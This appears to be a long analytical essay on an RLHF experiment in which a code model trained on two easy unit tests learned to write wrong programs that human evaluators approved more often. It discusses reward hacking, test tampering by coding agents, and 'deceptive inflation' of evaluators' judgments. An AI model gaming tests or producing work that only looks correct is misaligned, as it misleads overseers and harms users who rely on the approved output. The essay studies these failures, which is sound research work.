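As with the coin programs, a correct program and a wrong one that passes the two easy tests earn the same reward. Once nearly every program scores 1, none scores better than expected, so PPO stops pushing the model towards the correct program, even if the model can write it. When the reward includes all the tests, each of the ten tempting wrong programs scores 0, so training still pushes the model away from them and towards the correct one.

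This may also explain why removing the obviously broken programs barely changed correctness in the real experiment. On problems that the initial model could already solve, there was little left to gain. On problems it usually failed, wrong programs that pass two easy tests were probably far more common than correct ones, so they replaced most of the broken programs.

The control shows that not all reinforcement learning on these problems would have misled people to the same degree. It doesn't show that the reward's resemblance to human testing made the difference, because the two-test reward uses both fewer and easier tests than the full one. Training a model on two randomly chosen tests per problem would have helped to separate these factors, but the researchers don't report doing so.

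The control also shows that approval can be a poor basis for choosing between models. A developer who could see only how often people approved each trained model's programs would probably have picked the one trained on two easy tests, which had gained far more approval, even though only the other model had become better at programming.

### What an approval is worth

Someone about to use a program needs to know the chance that it is correct, given that an evaluator has approved it. The human false positive rate alone doesn't give this, because it also depends on how many of the model's programs are correct to begin with:

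chance that an approved program is correct = c × t ÷ (c × t + (1 − c) × f)

Here c is the share of all programs that are correct, t is the share of correct programs that evaluators approve, and f is the human false positive rate.

In a hypothetical set of 300 programs, 100 are correct and 200 are wrong, both before and after training. We assume that evaluators approve every correct program and that the measured false positive rates apply to all of the wrong ones.

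Evaluators approve the initial model's 100 correct programs and about 59 of its wrong ones, so an approved program has a 63% chance of being correct. They approve the trained model's 100 correct programs and about 96 of its wrong ones, which lowers that chance to 51%. The approval rate rises from 53% to 65%, although the trained model produces no more correct programs than the initial one.

The assumption that evaluators approve every correct program is optimistic. If 35% of the initial model's programs were correct and evaluators approved 29.6% of the wrong ones, wrongful approvals made up about 19% of all verdicts. The total error rate was 31.3%, so the other 12% of verdicts must have been rejections of correct programs, which means evaluators rejected roughly a third of the correct programs.

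If evaluators approve only two-thirds of the correct programs, approval is weaker evidence of correctness for both models. The chance that an approved program is correct is then 53% for the initial model and 41% for the trained one. A program picked at random, without evaluation, would have a 33% chance of being correct. For the trained model, ten minutes of evaluation by a skilled person therefore raises the chance by only about eight percentage points.

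The same false positive rates have different consequences for weaker and stronger models:

| Share of all programs that are correct | Evaluators approve every correct program: before → after | Evaluators approve two-thirds of them: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% → 19% | 20% → 13% |
| 33% | 63% → 51% | 53% → 41% |
| 90% | 97% → 95% | 95% → 93% |

The last row is speculative, because a much better model would make different mistakes and people might catch more or fewer of them. If the rates carried over, most of the protection would come from the model being right so often, and the evaluator would add little. The drop from 97% to 95% means the share of approved programs that are wrong rises by more than half, from 3.2% to 5.1%.

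## How wrong programs got past the evaluators

Wen and colleagues identify three ways the trained model's wrong programs escaped detection, based on the short explanations that evaluators wrote with each verdict. The programs passed the tests that evaluators wrote, were harder to read, and had fewer of the conspicuous mistakes that evaluators look for first. To illustrate these, they print a wrong program from each model for each of six problems. The evaluators caught only the initial model's six.

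| Problem | Evaluator's tests passed by the trained model's program | Benchmark tests passed, initial model | Benchmark tests passed, trained model | What gave the initial model's program away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in a text | All 4 | 0% | 26.8% | It failed the first test |
| Winter tyres | All 3 | 34.2% | 44.7% | It failed the first test |
| Two parallel lines | All 3 | 58.1% | 32.6% | A reader saw a missing condition |
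| Sums in an array | All (number not given) | 58.3% | 26.8% | A reader found the error in one function |
| Shuffled cups | All 2 | Not given | Not given | A reader saw code that could crash |
| Cinema tickets | All 5 | Not given | Not given | A reader thought the code could crash |

The figure of 26.8% appears for two programs written for different problems. One of the array figures may be a mistake. With fewer than 100 tests, a program can score 58.3% only if the number of tests is a multiple of 12, and no multiple of 12 in that range gives 26.8%.

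### What the evaluators' tests missed

Wen and colleagues don't print the evaluators' tests, but the programs are short enough to work out which inputs they get right.

The text problem asks for the length of the longest word outside brackets and the number of words inside them, with underscores separating words. The trained model's program correctly prints 3 and 1 for `cat_(dog)`. If the underscore is missing, as in `cat(dog)`, it prints 0 and 2, because it counts any word that ends at a bracket as a word inside brackets. It also miscounts when a pair of brackets contains two words. Someone who tested short, neatly formatted examples could easily have missed both errors, and this evaluator finished certain that the program was correct.

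The initial model's program for the same problem reads the first line of the input as the text, but that line gives the text's length. The program fails every benchmark test, and almost any test a person might write would expose the error. The trained model's program got further partly because it read its input correctly.

In the tyre problem, a driver starts the winter on summer tyres and needs winter tyres on freezing days, but the winter set wears out after k days of use. The program should print the smallest number of tyre changes, or −1 if the winter set can't cover every freezing day. The trained model's program divides the number of freezing days by k and rounds up. If k is 2 and only the last of three days is freezing, it correctly prints 1, while the initial model's program prints 0. If the first and third days are freezing and the second is warm, the driver has to change tyres three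 times, but the trained model's program prints 1.

The output of the program for the parallel lines problem depends even more heavily on the size of the input. The input is a row of points at various heights, and the program should print Yes if two separate parallel lines can cover all of them, with at least one point on each line. For three points, the fewest allowed, the trained model's program always prints Yes, which is right unless the points form a straight line. For five or more points, it always prints No if no two neighbours have the same height. An evaluator who tried a bent row of three points and a straight row of five would have seen two correct answers, but a zigzag of five points would have produced an incorrect No.

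In the array problem, every number is 1 or −1, and each query gives a range of positions. The answer is 1 if some rearrangement of the array makes the numbers in that range add up to zero. The trained model's program prints 0 for any range that includes the last position, so it fails on the array 1, −1 with a range covering both numbers, which is about the simplest input whose answer is 1. The initial model's program gets this input right.

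The cinema ticket program also fails on a very small input. It counts the 25 notes in the till but not the 50s, and it gives up one 25 for each customer who pays with a 100. For the queue 25 100 it prints YES, although the clerk has 25 and owes 75. (The invented ticket program described earlier was much better, since no queue of fewer than seven customers could expose it.)

Even so, this program gives the right answer for 36 of the 39 possible queues of one to three customers. Five tests drawn at random from the 39 would all pass 67% of the time. Many of these queues begin with a 50 or a 100, so the answer is obviously NO. If the evaluator used only queues that begin with a 25, the program would be right on 10 of 13, and five random tests would all pass 27% of the time.

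The cup program is nearly correct. It follows a bone under a row of cups as a magician swaps them, and the bone drops out if it reaches a hole. The program starts looking for holes only after the first swap, so it gives the wrong answer if the bone starts over a hole and the first swap moves it. It also searches the whole list of holes after every swap, which may be too slow for large inputs.

In these cases, a test "passed" if the evaluator was satisfied with the output. Some tests may therefore have passed because the evaluator expected the wrong answer, especially with the array and ticket programs, which fail on simple inputs.

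### Could these passes have been luck?

If the evaluators' tests had been independent random draws from the benchmark's tests, the p^k formula would give the chance that each program passed all of them:

- Words in a text: 0.268^4, or about 0.5%
- Winter tyres: 0.447^3, or about 9%
- Two parallel lines: 0.326^3, or about 3.5%

On the same assumption, the initial model's program for the parallel lines problem would have had a 20% chance of passing three tests, making it the more likely of the two to get past the evaluators. So the evaluators' tests probably weren't like random draws from the benchmark. They may have been a few small, tidy inputs, which these programs are much more likely to handle correctly than the benchmark's inputs.

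The percentages make the passes look more surprising than they were, because one evaluator's tests are not independent. In the extreme case, where a program passes either all of an evaluator's tests or none, the chance of passing all of them is p, and the three figures would rise to 27%, 45% and 33%.

Wen and colleagues also chose which examples to print, presumably for their clarity. If each of the 70 to 100 wrong programs used to calculate the trained model's false positive rate had a 3.5% chance of passing all its tests by luck, two to four would pass, enough to supply several of the printed examples.

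Evaluators approved 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs. If a typical wrong program is about as bad as the ones printed in the paper, that is far more than would pass three random tests by luck. But a program that passes 80% of the benchmark's tests would pass three random ones about half the time, and Wen and colleagues don't report the average share of the benchmark's tests that the wrong programs passed.

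### From reading the code to testing it

The other two routes depend on what evaluators did before they ran any tests. Wen and colleagues observed that evaluators often began by scanning the code for places where it might crash on an unusual input. A common example is out-of-range indexing, where a program tries to read the eleventh item in a list of ten. An evaluator who finds such a place can reject the program without running it.

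The initial model's cup program was easy to reject in this way. It looks up the item after a given position in a list, which fails if that position is the last. The trained model's program has no such lookup, so the evaluator went on to write two tests, and both passed. Training should remove such mistakes, since a program that crashes on an easy test earns no reward.

In the ticket problem, the initial model's program looks at the two customers before the current one, even when there are no earlier customers. Evaluators correctly judged the program wrong, but they did so because they mistook these lookups for an out-of-range error, and Wen and colleagues describe them that way too. The program is in Python, where position −1 means the last item in a list, so the lookups never crash. The program is wrong because it prints NO for the queue 25 25 50 100, when the correct answer is YES.

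The trained model's programs may have benefited from looking safer as well as being safer. Evaluators' habit of rejecting code that looks risky could also explain why they rejected some correct programs.

If nothing looks likely to crash, an evaluator can try to follow the program's logic. Helper functions, which are named pieces of code that each do one job, make this easier because a reader can check each one separately. In the array problem, the initial model put its rule in a function called `check`, which looks only at the two ends of the range, and evaluators found the error there. The trained model's program has no helper functions and puts its logic in nested loops and conditions. Evaluators put more effort into writing tests for this program, and it passed them all.

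Wen and colleagues measured readability in both models' wrong programs by counting helper functions and calculating cyclomatic complexity, a measure that Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. For a single block it can be calculated as:

cyclomatic complexity = number of decision points + 1

The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and higher complexity on average. Complexity rises with the number of decision points, which are places where the program can go one way or another, such as an "if" or the start of a loop. In the parallel lines problem, the initial model's program has a complexity of 6 and the trained model's has 12, counting each condition and loop once.

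Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because some of the trained model's programs are easy to read. Both tyre programs have a complexity of 4 and no helper functions, and the trained model's cup program is about a dozen plain lines. The researchers also don't report whether evaluators made more mistakes on the more complex programs, which would test more directly whether complexity misled them.

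The reason training made the code harder to read is unclear. The training reward depended only on two test results, so it did not directly favor either confusing or clear code. The model may have drifted away from the style of the reference solutions it had learned to imitate. The critique in ICLR Blogposts suggests another possible cause, a limit on output length that may have encouraged denser programs.

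Whatever the cause, both changes make reading the code less useful. An evaluator who can't find a suspicious line or follow the logic has to judge the program from a few tests, and the trained model was rewarded for passing easy tests. Evaluators tested the trained model's programs slightly more and spent slightly longer on them, which fits this explanation but doesn't suggest that they worked very differently.

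### The missing pass rate

It would help to know how much each route contributed. In a simple model, a wrong program gets approved if the evaluator doesn't catch it by reading and it then passes all the evaluator's tests:

false positive rate = (1 − share caught by reading) × share of the rest that pass the tests

Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators caught half of the initial model's wrong programs by reading. To match the measured rate of 29.6%, about 59% of the rest must have passed their tests. Two quite different changes could then have produced the trained model's 47.9%:

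| | Caught by reading | Share of the rest that pass the tests | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 50% | 59% | 29.6% |
| Trained model, if only the test results changed | 50% | 96% | 47.9% |
| Trained model, if only the reading changed | 19% | 59% | 47.9% |

If only the test results changed, the trained model became much better at passing evaluators' tests. If the only change was in what evaluators could tell from reading the code, the model became no better at passing their tests, and its programs were just harder to reject by reading them.

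The overall pass rate on evaluator-written tests would help a lot to distinguish these, but Wen and colleagues don't report it for either model. They write that the initial model's wrong programs "typically fail" the first test and that the trained model's can pass all three to five, although the cup program faced only two. They don't say how often either happened. The trained model's program did better on two of the four problems with benchmark scores and worse on the other two, so those scores don't make up for the missing figures.

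Even comparing the two models' pass rates would not be completely fair. No evaluator saw the same problem twice, so different people tested the two programs for each problem, usually with different inputs. The tyre problem is the only printed case in which the researchers say the trained model's program passed the same test that the initial model's program failed.

Running every evaluator's tests on both models' programs for the same problem would remove that difference. The researchers collected the tests during the study, so they could presumably do this without new evaluators. Others could make a similar measurement by recruiting people to write new tests and using the trained model, which is on Hugging Face.

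## Is passing the evaluators' tests a hack or partial competence?

A programmer who handles easy inputs well and hard ones badly will write wrong programs that pass easy tests, without anticipating the tests or cheating. A model's wrong programs could pass evaluators' tests for the same reason. Wen and colleagues' conclusion that language models "may learn to predict and hack" these tests implies that the trained model anticipates which inputs people will try, and that passing them is cheating.

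Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training rewarded the model for programs that pass two simple tests.
2. Evaluators also judge programs by a few simple tests.
3. The model never saw the evaluators' tests during training.
4. Its wrong programs nevertheless pass those tests more often than the initial model's wrong programs do.
5. The model may therefore have learned to predict the evaluators' tests and hack them.

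### Checking the premises

The premise about the reward is true by design, but it gives no reason to think the model was targeting the evaluators. The reward depended only on the two tests, so training never favoured wrong programs for being wrong.

The premise that evaluators also use simple tests uses "simple" in two senses. The evaluators' tests were simple for a person, while the tests in the training reward were simple for the initial model's programs. The reward agreed fairly well with human verdicts, but a program that is right on most easy inputs of any kind would satisfy both the reward and the evaluators.

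The evaluators wrote their tests after training, so the model can't have memorised them and is unlikely to have passed by special-casing them. But the timing doesn't help us tell whether the model predicted what the evaluators would test or can handle easy inputs in general, because a programmer with that general ability would also pass easy tests written by strangers.

The model may have already seen some of the evaluators' tests in its prompts. According to the critique in ICLR Blogposts, the prompts contained the programming problem "and its tests". If this means the worked examples that often accompany a problem, evaluators could have copied the same examples, as some of the students in Bijlsma and colleagues' study did, and the model would not have had to predict those tests. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the evaluators' tests repeated an example.

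The claim about pass rates is probably true, although, as mentioned earlier, the researchers published no overall figures.

Even if all four premises hold, they leave out two things the conclusion requires. To predict evaluators' tests, the model would need information about which inputs people choose, beyond how difficult those inputs are, and its programs would have to reflect that information.

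### The case for partial competence

If training made the model better at easy inputs but not at hard ones, that alone would explain the main results. Evaluators choose inputs they can solve in their heads, so they would see more correct outputs and approve more programs. Correctness would stay level because a program counts as correct only if it also handles the hard inputs. The model would need no information about evaluators, because the training reward and the evaluators both happen to test easy inputs.

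People learning to program go through a similar stage. They stop misreading the input and writing code that crashes, and their remaining mistakes are harder to find. If a teacher gave every program the same three easy tests, a growing share of a student's wrong programs would pass as the student improved.

The control model provides some support for this. Wen and colleagues trained it on all the tests, so it could not gain reward by satisfying a weak evaluator, but its false positive rate also seems to have risen, though much less. Part of the 18-point rise in the main experiment may therefore come from the model getting better at programming, and the rest from a reward based on only two tests.

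Partial competence doesn't explain everything. Two of the trained model's printed programs did worse on the benchmark than the initial model's programs for the same problems. A model that had only improved on easy inputs should have done as well as before on the others. But performance on hard inputs could also have declined because the reward didn't depend on them, and a few selected examples can't show whether this happened. Improvement on easy inputs also doesn't explain why the code became harder to read, although predicting people's tests wouldn't explain that either.

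Partial competence better explains why the programs passed the evaluators' tests, because it relies only on something the training reward is known to have encouraged. The models may have predicted the tests, but the experiment provides no specific evidence that they did.

### Hacking without prediction or intent

Evaluators' approval rose while correctness barely changed. That fits the earlier definition of reward hacking whether the model predicted the tests or just got better at easy inputs, so reward hacking can happen through partial competence.

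Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, describes this kind of failure mathematically. Xu writes the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part:

true reward = training reward + missing reward

In the programming experiment, a wrong program that passes the two easy tests has a training reward of 1 and a missing reward of −1. A correct program has the same training reward but a missing reward of 0. Xu proves that a model can be optimal for the training reward and still fall short on the true reward if, at some point, it had another choice that was just as good for the training reward and better for the missing reward. Xu calls such a model a "clever slacker" and describes its behaviour as rational rather than disobedient.

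*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves more generally that, under five assumptions including limited resources and limited evaluation, any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover. The two-test reward, for example, didn't cover correct output on hard inputs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, likewise notes that this kind of neglect doesn't require a malicious agent.

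On this view, hacking happens in a training run, so you can't identify it from a single program. A beginner and a trained model might write identical coin programs that always take the largest coin. The model may have made the same mistake as the beginner, but training also made such programs more common because they scored well.

However, the definition is broad enough to cover any training that raises the score without changing performance on the true goal. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a narrower definition in *Correlated Proxies*. They require the stand-in reward to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting model, since otherwise it was never a reasonable stand-in. Reward hacking then occurs if a model optimised for the stand-in has a lower true reward than the starting model. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars rewarded for average traffic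 speed learn to block the motorway's entry ramps, which speeds up motorway traffic but leaves other drivers stuck.

By this standard, the programming result is not reward hacking if the true reward is correctness, because correctness did not fall. The critique in ICLR Blogposts also defines reward hacking as requiring the true reward to fall.

The answer changes if developers care about what happens after the evaluation. In the earlier hypothetical set of 300 programs, evaluators approved all 100 correct programs from each model, along with 59 wrong ones from the initial model and 96 from the trained one. Suppose each approved correct program gives its users 1 unit of benefit and each approved wrong one does them 1 unit of harm. The net benefit then falls from 41 for the initial model to 4 for the trained one. It would fall if approved wrong programs did any harm, so the result would also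 meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

### Four ways to pass without solving the problem

"Hacking a unit test" can refer to several kinds of behaviour, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining them into a single rate.

- **Special-casing.** The program returns stored answers for the test inputs it recognises.
- **Interference.** The program, or the agent that wrote it, changes the testing process so that a wrong output still counts as a pass. It might alter the tests themselves, the timer or the record of the results.
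- **Narrow correctness.** The program applies a general method to every input, but the method is right only for simple ones.
- **An admitted partial solution.** The program works only on some inputs, and it makes this clear, either in an accompanying note or by stopping with a message when it receives an input it can't handle.

| | A new simple input | A hard input | What a careful evaluator would conclude |
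|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing | Usually wrong | Usually wrong | It is wrong, after one fresh test |
| Interference | Recorded as a pass | Recorded as a pass | It is correct, unless the evaluator checks the testing process |
| Narrow correctness | Right | Often wrong | It is correct, if all the tests are simple |
| Admitted partial solution | Right | The program declines or warns | It is incomplete |

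The trained model's printed programs are correct on simple inputs at best, and a few fail even on very small ones. They contain no lists of memorised answers and don't interfere with the testing process.

A partial solution labeled as incomplete can produce the same outputs on easy tests as a narrow program, but it doesn't mislead anyone. The two-test reward depended only on outputs, so a note about the program's limits wouldn't have affected it. Real evaluators would probably have penalized such a note, because they had to judge whether the program was correct and the note would have shown that it wasn't. Training on their verdicts would therefore have created an incentive to leave the note out.

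Other researchers use the word "hack" more broadly. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 ways coding agents exploit their rewards, including altering tests, recognising test inputs and writing only the parts of a program that the tests exercise. The last resembles narrow correctness, but an agent can do it on purpose only if it can find out what the tests cover. Wen and colleagues' model had at most the examples in its prompt to show what the tests covered.

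Wang and Huang conjecture that agents beyond some level of capability will move from exploiting an evaluation to damaging the evaluation system itself. If so, narrow correctness and interference may call for different precautions, because better tests help against narrow programs but are of little use if an agent can change them.

#### A correct program that is too slow

An evaluator who tries only small inputs will approve a program that is correct but slow, like the tree program described earlier. If the benchmark includes large inputs and a time limit, the approval counts as a mistake.

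A program that gives the right outputs but runs slowly is correct unless speed was part of the task, in which case it is only narrowly correct. Deshpande and colleagues count deliberately inefficient code as a hack, but slowness earns no reward in itself. A model probably writes slow programs because they are easier to get right and a reward based on small inputs doesn't penalise them.

#### A lookup table for small inputs

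A coin program could use a table that stores the right answer for every amount under a dollar. If the program only has to handle American coins and amounts under a dollar, the table is a complete, if inelegant, solution. A table containing only the three amounts that a known test uses is special-casing.

Suppose instead that the program has to handle any amount, and it uses the table for amounts below a dollar and a faulty rule for amounts above. An evaluator who tries new small amounts will see only correct answers, just as with a narrow program. The evaluator can't distinguish the two programs by outputs alone and would have to read the code.

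It also helps to ask whether different tests would have changed the table's entries. Different tests in training produced a different model, as the control shows. But once trained, the model wrote each program before any evaluator had chosen an input, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it would have written a different program for a different evaluator.

#### A program that passes every benchmark test and is still wrong

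The experiment counts such a program as correct, so if an evaluator finds the error and rejects the program, that rejection counts as a mistake. Yet the program has the same flaw as one that fools an evaluator who has three tests, except that it passed a stronger set of tests.

Training on all the benchmark tests removes wrong programs that fail them but not wrong programs that pass. Some of the control model's improvement could therefore come from wrong programs that happen to pass the benchmark. Whether a program counts as a hack depends on the standard used to judge it, and the experiment's standard is also a proxy for correctness.

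### When a stand-in reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a stand-in reward could ever make the true result worse. Let J be the average reward that a model earns. Two rewards are hackable if there are two possible models, A and B, such that

J₁(A) < J₁(B) and J₂(A) > J₂(B)

In other words, the two rewards rank A and B in opposite orders. The models only need to be possible, even if nobody has trained them.

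The two-test reward looks safe at first because it never ranks two programs for the same problem in the opposite order from the true reward. A program that earns less training reward than another must have failed at least one of the two easy tests. The true reward requires passing all the tests, including those two, so the failing program's true reward is 0 and can't be higher than the other's.

But a language model chooses among programs with certain probabilities, and averages can conflict even if individual programs don't:

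| | Average training reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Model A writes a correct program half the time and a visibly broken one half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model B always writes a wrong program that passes the two easy tests | 1 | 0 |

The training reward favours model B and the true reward favours model A, so the pair is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that hackable rewards are almost unavoidable. If a model may choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all possible models identically or if one of them gives every model the same score. Adding tests doesn't solve the problem as long as some wrong program passes all 34, because a model that always writes that program will outscore one that writes correct programs half the time and broken ones otherwise.

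Skalse and colleagues show that if only a finite number of models are possible, and at least two of them behave differently, imperfect but unhackable rewards always exist. In one of their examples, a robot should clean three equally important rooms and can't partly clean a room. A reward that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable, because a higher score never means fewer clean rooms. If the reward counts only one room, the robot can hack it, since it scores more by cleaning only that room than by cleaning the other two.

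In the experiment, the model trained on two easy tests and the control seem to rank in opposite orders by approval and by correctness. This isn't true of the initial and trained models, because correctness did not fall with training.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, and they stress that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking. Nearly every practical reward is hackable by this definition, so a developer can't use the label to predict which training runs will go wrong. But the definition does imply that slightly better tests wouldn't make a reward safe to optimise without limit.

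### An evaluator who sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who have incomplete information. In their model, an evaluator sees some evidence of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the system by the value it expects under that belief. Training then raises this apparent value, which can differ from the true value in two directions:

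overestimation = apparent value − true value, if this is positive, and otherwise 0

underestimation = true value − apparent value, if this is positive, and otherwise 0

They use these quantities to define two failures, each relative to a reference system. A system shows **deceptive inflation** when its average overestimation is higher than the reference's and it also looks better than the reference. It shows **overjustification** when its average underestimation and its true value are both lower than the reference's.

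The examples involve an assistant that installs software while a person reads the log. In one, the assistant can hide error messages. If the person doesn't suspect this, a hidden failure looks better than a visible one, so training favours hiding errors, which is called deceptive inflation. In another, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log by default. If the person is too sceptical when the log shows nothing, training favours overjustification, where the assistant produces a long log to prove the installation worked, even though the person would rather not read it.

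Their theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. Under that assumption, a system that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the system that is actually best but doesn't appear so.

On average, apparent value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. The system that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the other system, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation.

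#### Applying the account to unit tests

Lang and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' experiment as evidence consistent with deceptive inflation, but they don't work out the case of unit tests, so the following adaptation is not theirs. Suppose every evaluator of a given problem runs the program on the same k inputs and knows the right outputs. A program that fails on any of these inputs is clearly wrong. If it passes all k, the evaluator assigns probability b to it being correct.

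| Program | True value | Apparent value | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | b | 0 | 1 − b |
| Wrong, but passes all k tests | 0 | b | b | 0 |
| Fails at least one of the k tests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let b be 0.8, and suppose that 35% of each model's programs are correct. Another 20% of the initial model's programs are wrong but pass, compared with 45% of the trained model's. Apparent value rises from 0.44 to 0.64 and average overestimation from 0.16 to 0.36, while true value stays at 0.35. The trained model shows deceptive inflation relative to the initial model.

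The theorem doesn't apply here, where its reference is a different one, the best possible system. A model that wrote only correct programs would have an apparent value of b, the highest available, so it would both look best and be best. Evaluators who see only k outputs can't tell correct programs from wrong ones that pass, but they don't prefer the wrong ones.

That changes if wrong programs look better than correct ones. Suppose the correct solutions to a problem are long and hard to follow, so evaluators give them a 70% chance of being correct, but they give a short wrong program 90%. The model that evaluators rate highest then writes only wrong programs. Compared with a model that writes only correct ones, its average overestimation rises from 0 to 0.9, so this is deceptive inflation. Underestimation also falls from 0.3 to 0 while the true value falls from 1 to 0, so this meets the definition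 of overjustification too, even though the model has no correct work to justify. Lang and colleagues report a similar case, in which an assistant that skips an installation altogether meets both definitions.

A more natural case of overjustification would be a model that writes a slow program because evaluators can follow it. Suppose a fast program is worth 1 but evaluators value it at only 0.6, while a slow, readable one is worth 0.8 and they value it at 0.75. Training would favour the slow program. Evaluators would judge its value more accurately, but it would be worth less than the fast one.

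Lang and colleagues point out that the gap between apparent and true value disappears if the evaluator knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly. In the example with 35% correct programs, an evaluator who knew each model's record would give a passing program a 64% chance of being correct before training and 44% afterwards. The average apparent value would then equal the true value, 0.35, both times. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had no such record because they didn't know which model had written a program.

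Real evaluators choose different inputs, so what they see is partly random, which the theorem doesn't allow. Unlike the evaluators in the theorem, they can also read the code, which gives them evidence about inputs they never try.

Lang and colleagues calculate deceptive inflation entirely from averages, so the word "deceptive" may suggest more than their definition includes. They note that other researchers' accounts of deception also include intention. A narrow program can meet their definition even if the model that wrote it has no representation of an evaluator.

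### Observations that would separate the readings

If the trained model only got better at easy inputs, it should do equally well on all inputs of the same difficulty. If it learned what evaluators tend to try, it should do better on those inputs than on equally easy ones that people rarely type. Long queues with an obvious answer would help tell these apart, because they are easy for a program but tedious for a person to enter.

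The table shows what each explanation might look like in the pass rates of wrong programs. The numbers are invented.

| Inputs | Initial model | Trained model, if it only got better at easy inputs | Trained model, if it learned evaluators' habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, and typical of evaluators | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| Equally easy, but unlike evaluators' tests | 50% | 85% | 60% |
| Hard | 20% | 20% | 20% |

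Researchers would need to set aside tests that repeat examples from the problem description and measure difficulty independently, for example by how often wrong programs from other models and from people fail on each input. A fall in the bottom row would instead indicate that training had traded accuracy on hard inputs for accuracy on easy ones.

Researchers could also train a model on different tests, with two per problem that are easy for programs to pass but unlike anything a person would type. If the model's wrong programs still fooled evaluators just as often, the reward's resemblance to human testing would have contributed little. If they fooled evaluators much less often, the resemblance would matter, though that still wouldn't show that the model predicts anything.

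A more direct check for prediction would be to tell the trained model how evaluators will test its program. For the same problem, one prompt could mention a few small inputs and another thousands of large ones. A model with only partial competence should write similar programs for both prompts. If the trained model wrote narrow programs only when the prompt mentioned small inputs, that would be strong evidence that it uses information about the evaluator. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence against prediction, because the extra sentence might have no effect on a seven-billion-parameter model trained on plain problem descriptions.

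Researchers could also ask evaluators to write unusual inputs instead of the first ones that come to mind. The trained model's programs would probably fail more often, but unusual inputs also tend to be harder. The evidence would favour the view that the model predicts evaluators' tests only if the pass rate fell further than the added difficulty could explain.

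## Did flaws in the training set-up cause the effect?

If mistakes in the training code made the model write misleading programs, the experiment would be little evidence about RLHF done properly. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll argue that such mistakes may explain much of what Wen and colleagues found. They noticed the problems while rerunning the original code, which they had planned to extend by replacing human feedback with AI feedback.

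They sent their first results to Wen and colleagues in late 2024 and posted the critique on LessWrong, a discussion forum, on 1 December 2025. The version in ICLR Blogposts (2026) is dated 27 April 2026. ICLR, the machine learning conference that had published the original paper a year earlier, runs the blog posts as a separate track. Its *Call For Blogposts* invites posts that point out shortcomings in past work or discuss reproducibility, and offers accepted authors a place in the poster session. Reviewers assess the posts, but a blog post is a lighter form of publication than a conference paper. Only the LessWrong version includes Wen and colleagues' reply.

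The critics accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF, where hired annotators judge the outputs.

### Cut-off problems and short programs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. According to the critique in ICLR Blogposts, the training code limited a problem and its solution to 768 tokens in total. It reserved 384 of these for the solution, so it kept only the first 384 tokens of the problem.

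Chandna and colleagues counted the affected problems by adding a marker to the end of every description and checking whether it was still there. It was missing in roughly 30% of cases. They report about 35% in their summary, for prompts that include a problem's tests as well as its description. They don't explain the difference, but the additional text could account for it.

APPS descriptions usually end with the required output format and some worked examples, so these are most likely to disappear. A model that doesn't know exactly what the program should do may write code for several possibilities. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this could have made the programs more complex, since every extra case needs another branch.

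It's less clear that truncated problem descriptions would make errors harder to catch, because a program written without the output format will often print the wrong thing on the first test. This flaw could have increased or reduced the main effect, although the critics expect every flaw they found to have inflated it.

The limit on output could have affected the style of the code more directly. A Python program that breaks off in the middle of a line usually won't run, so it earns no reward even if the finished version would have been correct. The limit leaves room for perhaps 30 to 50 short lines, so training favours programs that fit. Leaving out helper functions is one way to save space, because each needs a line to define it and more code to call it.

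The output limit explains the missing helper functions better than it explains the higher complexity. Branches use up tokens too, so a tight limit should discourage them. The two flaws together could produce both changes if cut descriptions led the model to add branches and the output limit led it to drop helper functions. Some of the trained model's printed programs, such as the dozen-line cup program, are far shorter than the limit, but a model trained under a limit might write compactly even when it has room to spare.

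The output limit might also have made the initial model look worse. Some of the reference solutions it learned to imitate are longer than 384 tokens, and the released code doesn't include that stage of training, so it doesn't show whether the researchers cut them to fit. Chandna and colleagues point out that the model may have learned to write incomplete programs if the solutions were cut, or programs that ran past the limit if they weren't.

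If the same limit applied when the models wrote programs for the evaluators, some of the initial model's programs would have been cut off partway through, and evaluators could easily have rejected them. Reinforcement learning would have taught the model to finish its programs, and the human false positive rate would have risen because the easiest errors to catch had gone. Evaluators' reasons for rejecting the six printed programs don't mention unfinished code, but six selected examples can't show how common it was.

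### How much the cut descriptions could explain

Chandna and colleagues ran only the released initial model on APPS and did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluation. In the LessWrong version, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws accounted for most of the programming effect, and they call for more analysis.

A rough calculation supports their caution. The human false positive rate rose by 18.3 percentage points, from 29.6%. The calculation assumes that cut descriptions caused the entire rise, so problems with complete descriptions showed none, and that both kinds of problem started from the same rate.

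| Share of wrong programs written for cut descriptions | Rise needed on those programs | Their false positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 61 points | 91% |
| 35% | 52 points | 82% |
| 50% | 37 points | 66% |

The last row allows for the possibility that problems with long descriptions are harder and therefore more common among the problems both models failed. The first two rows seem implausible because evaluators would have had to approve nearly every wrong program written from an incomplete description.

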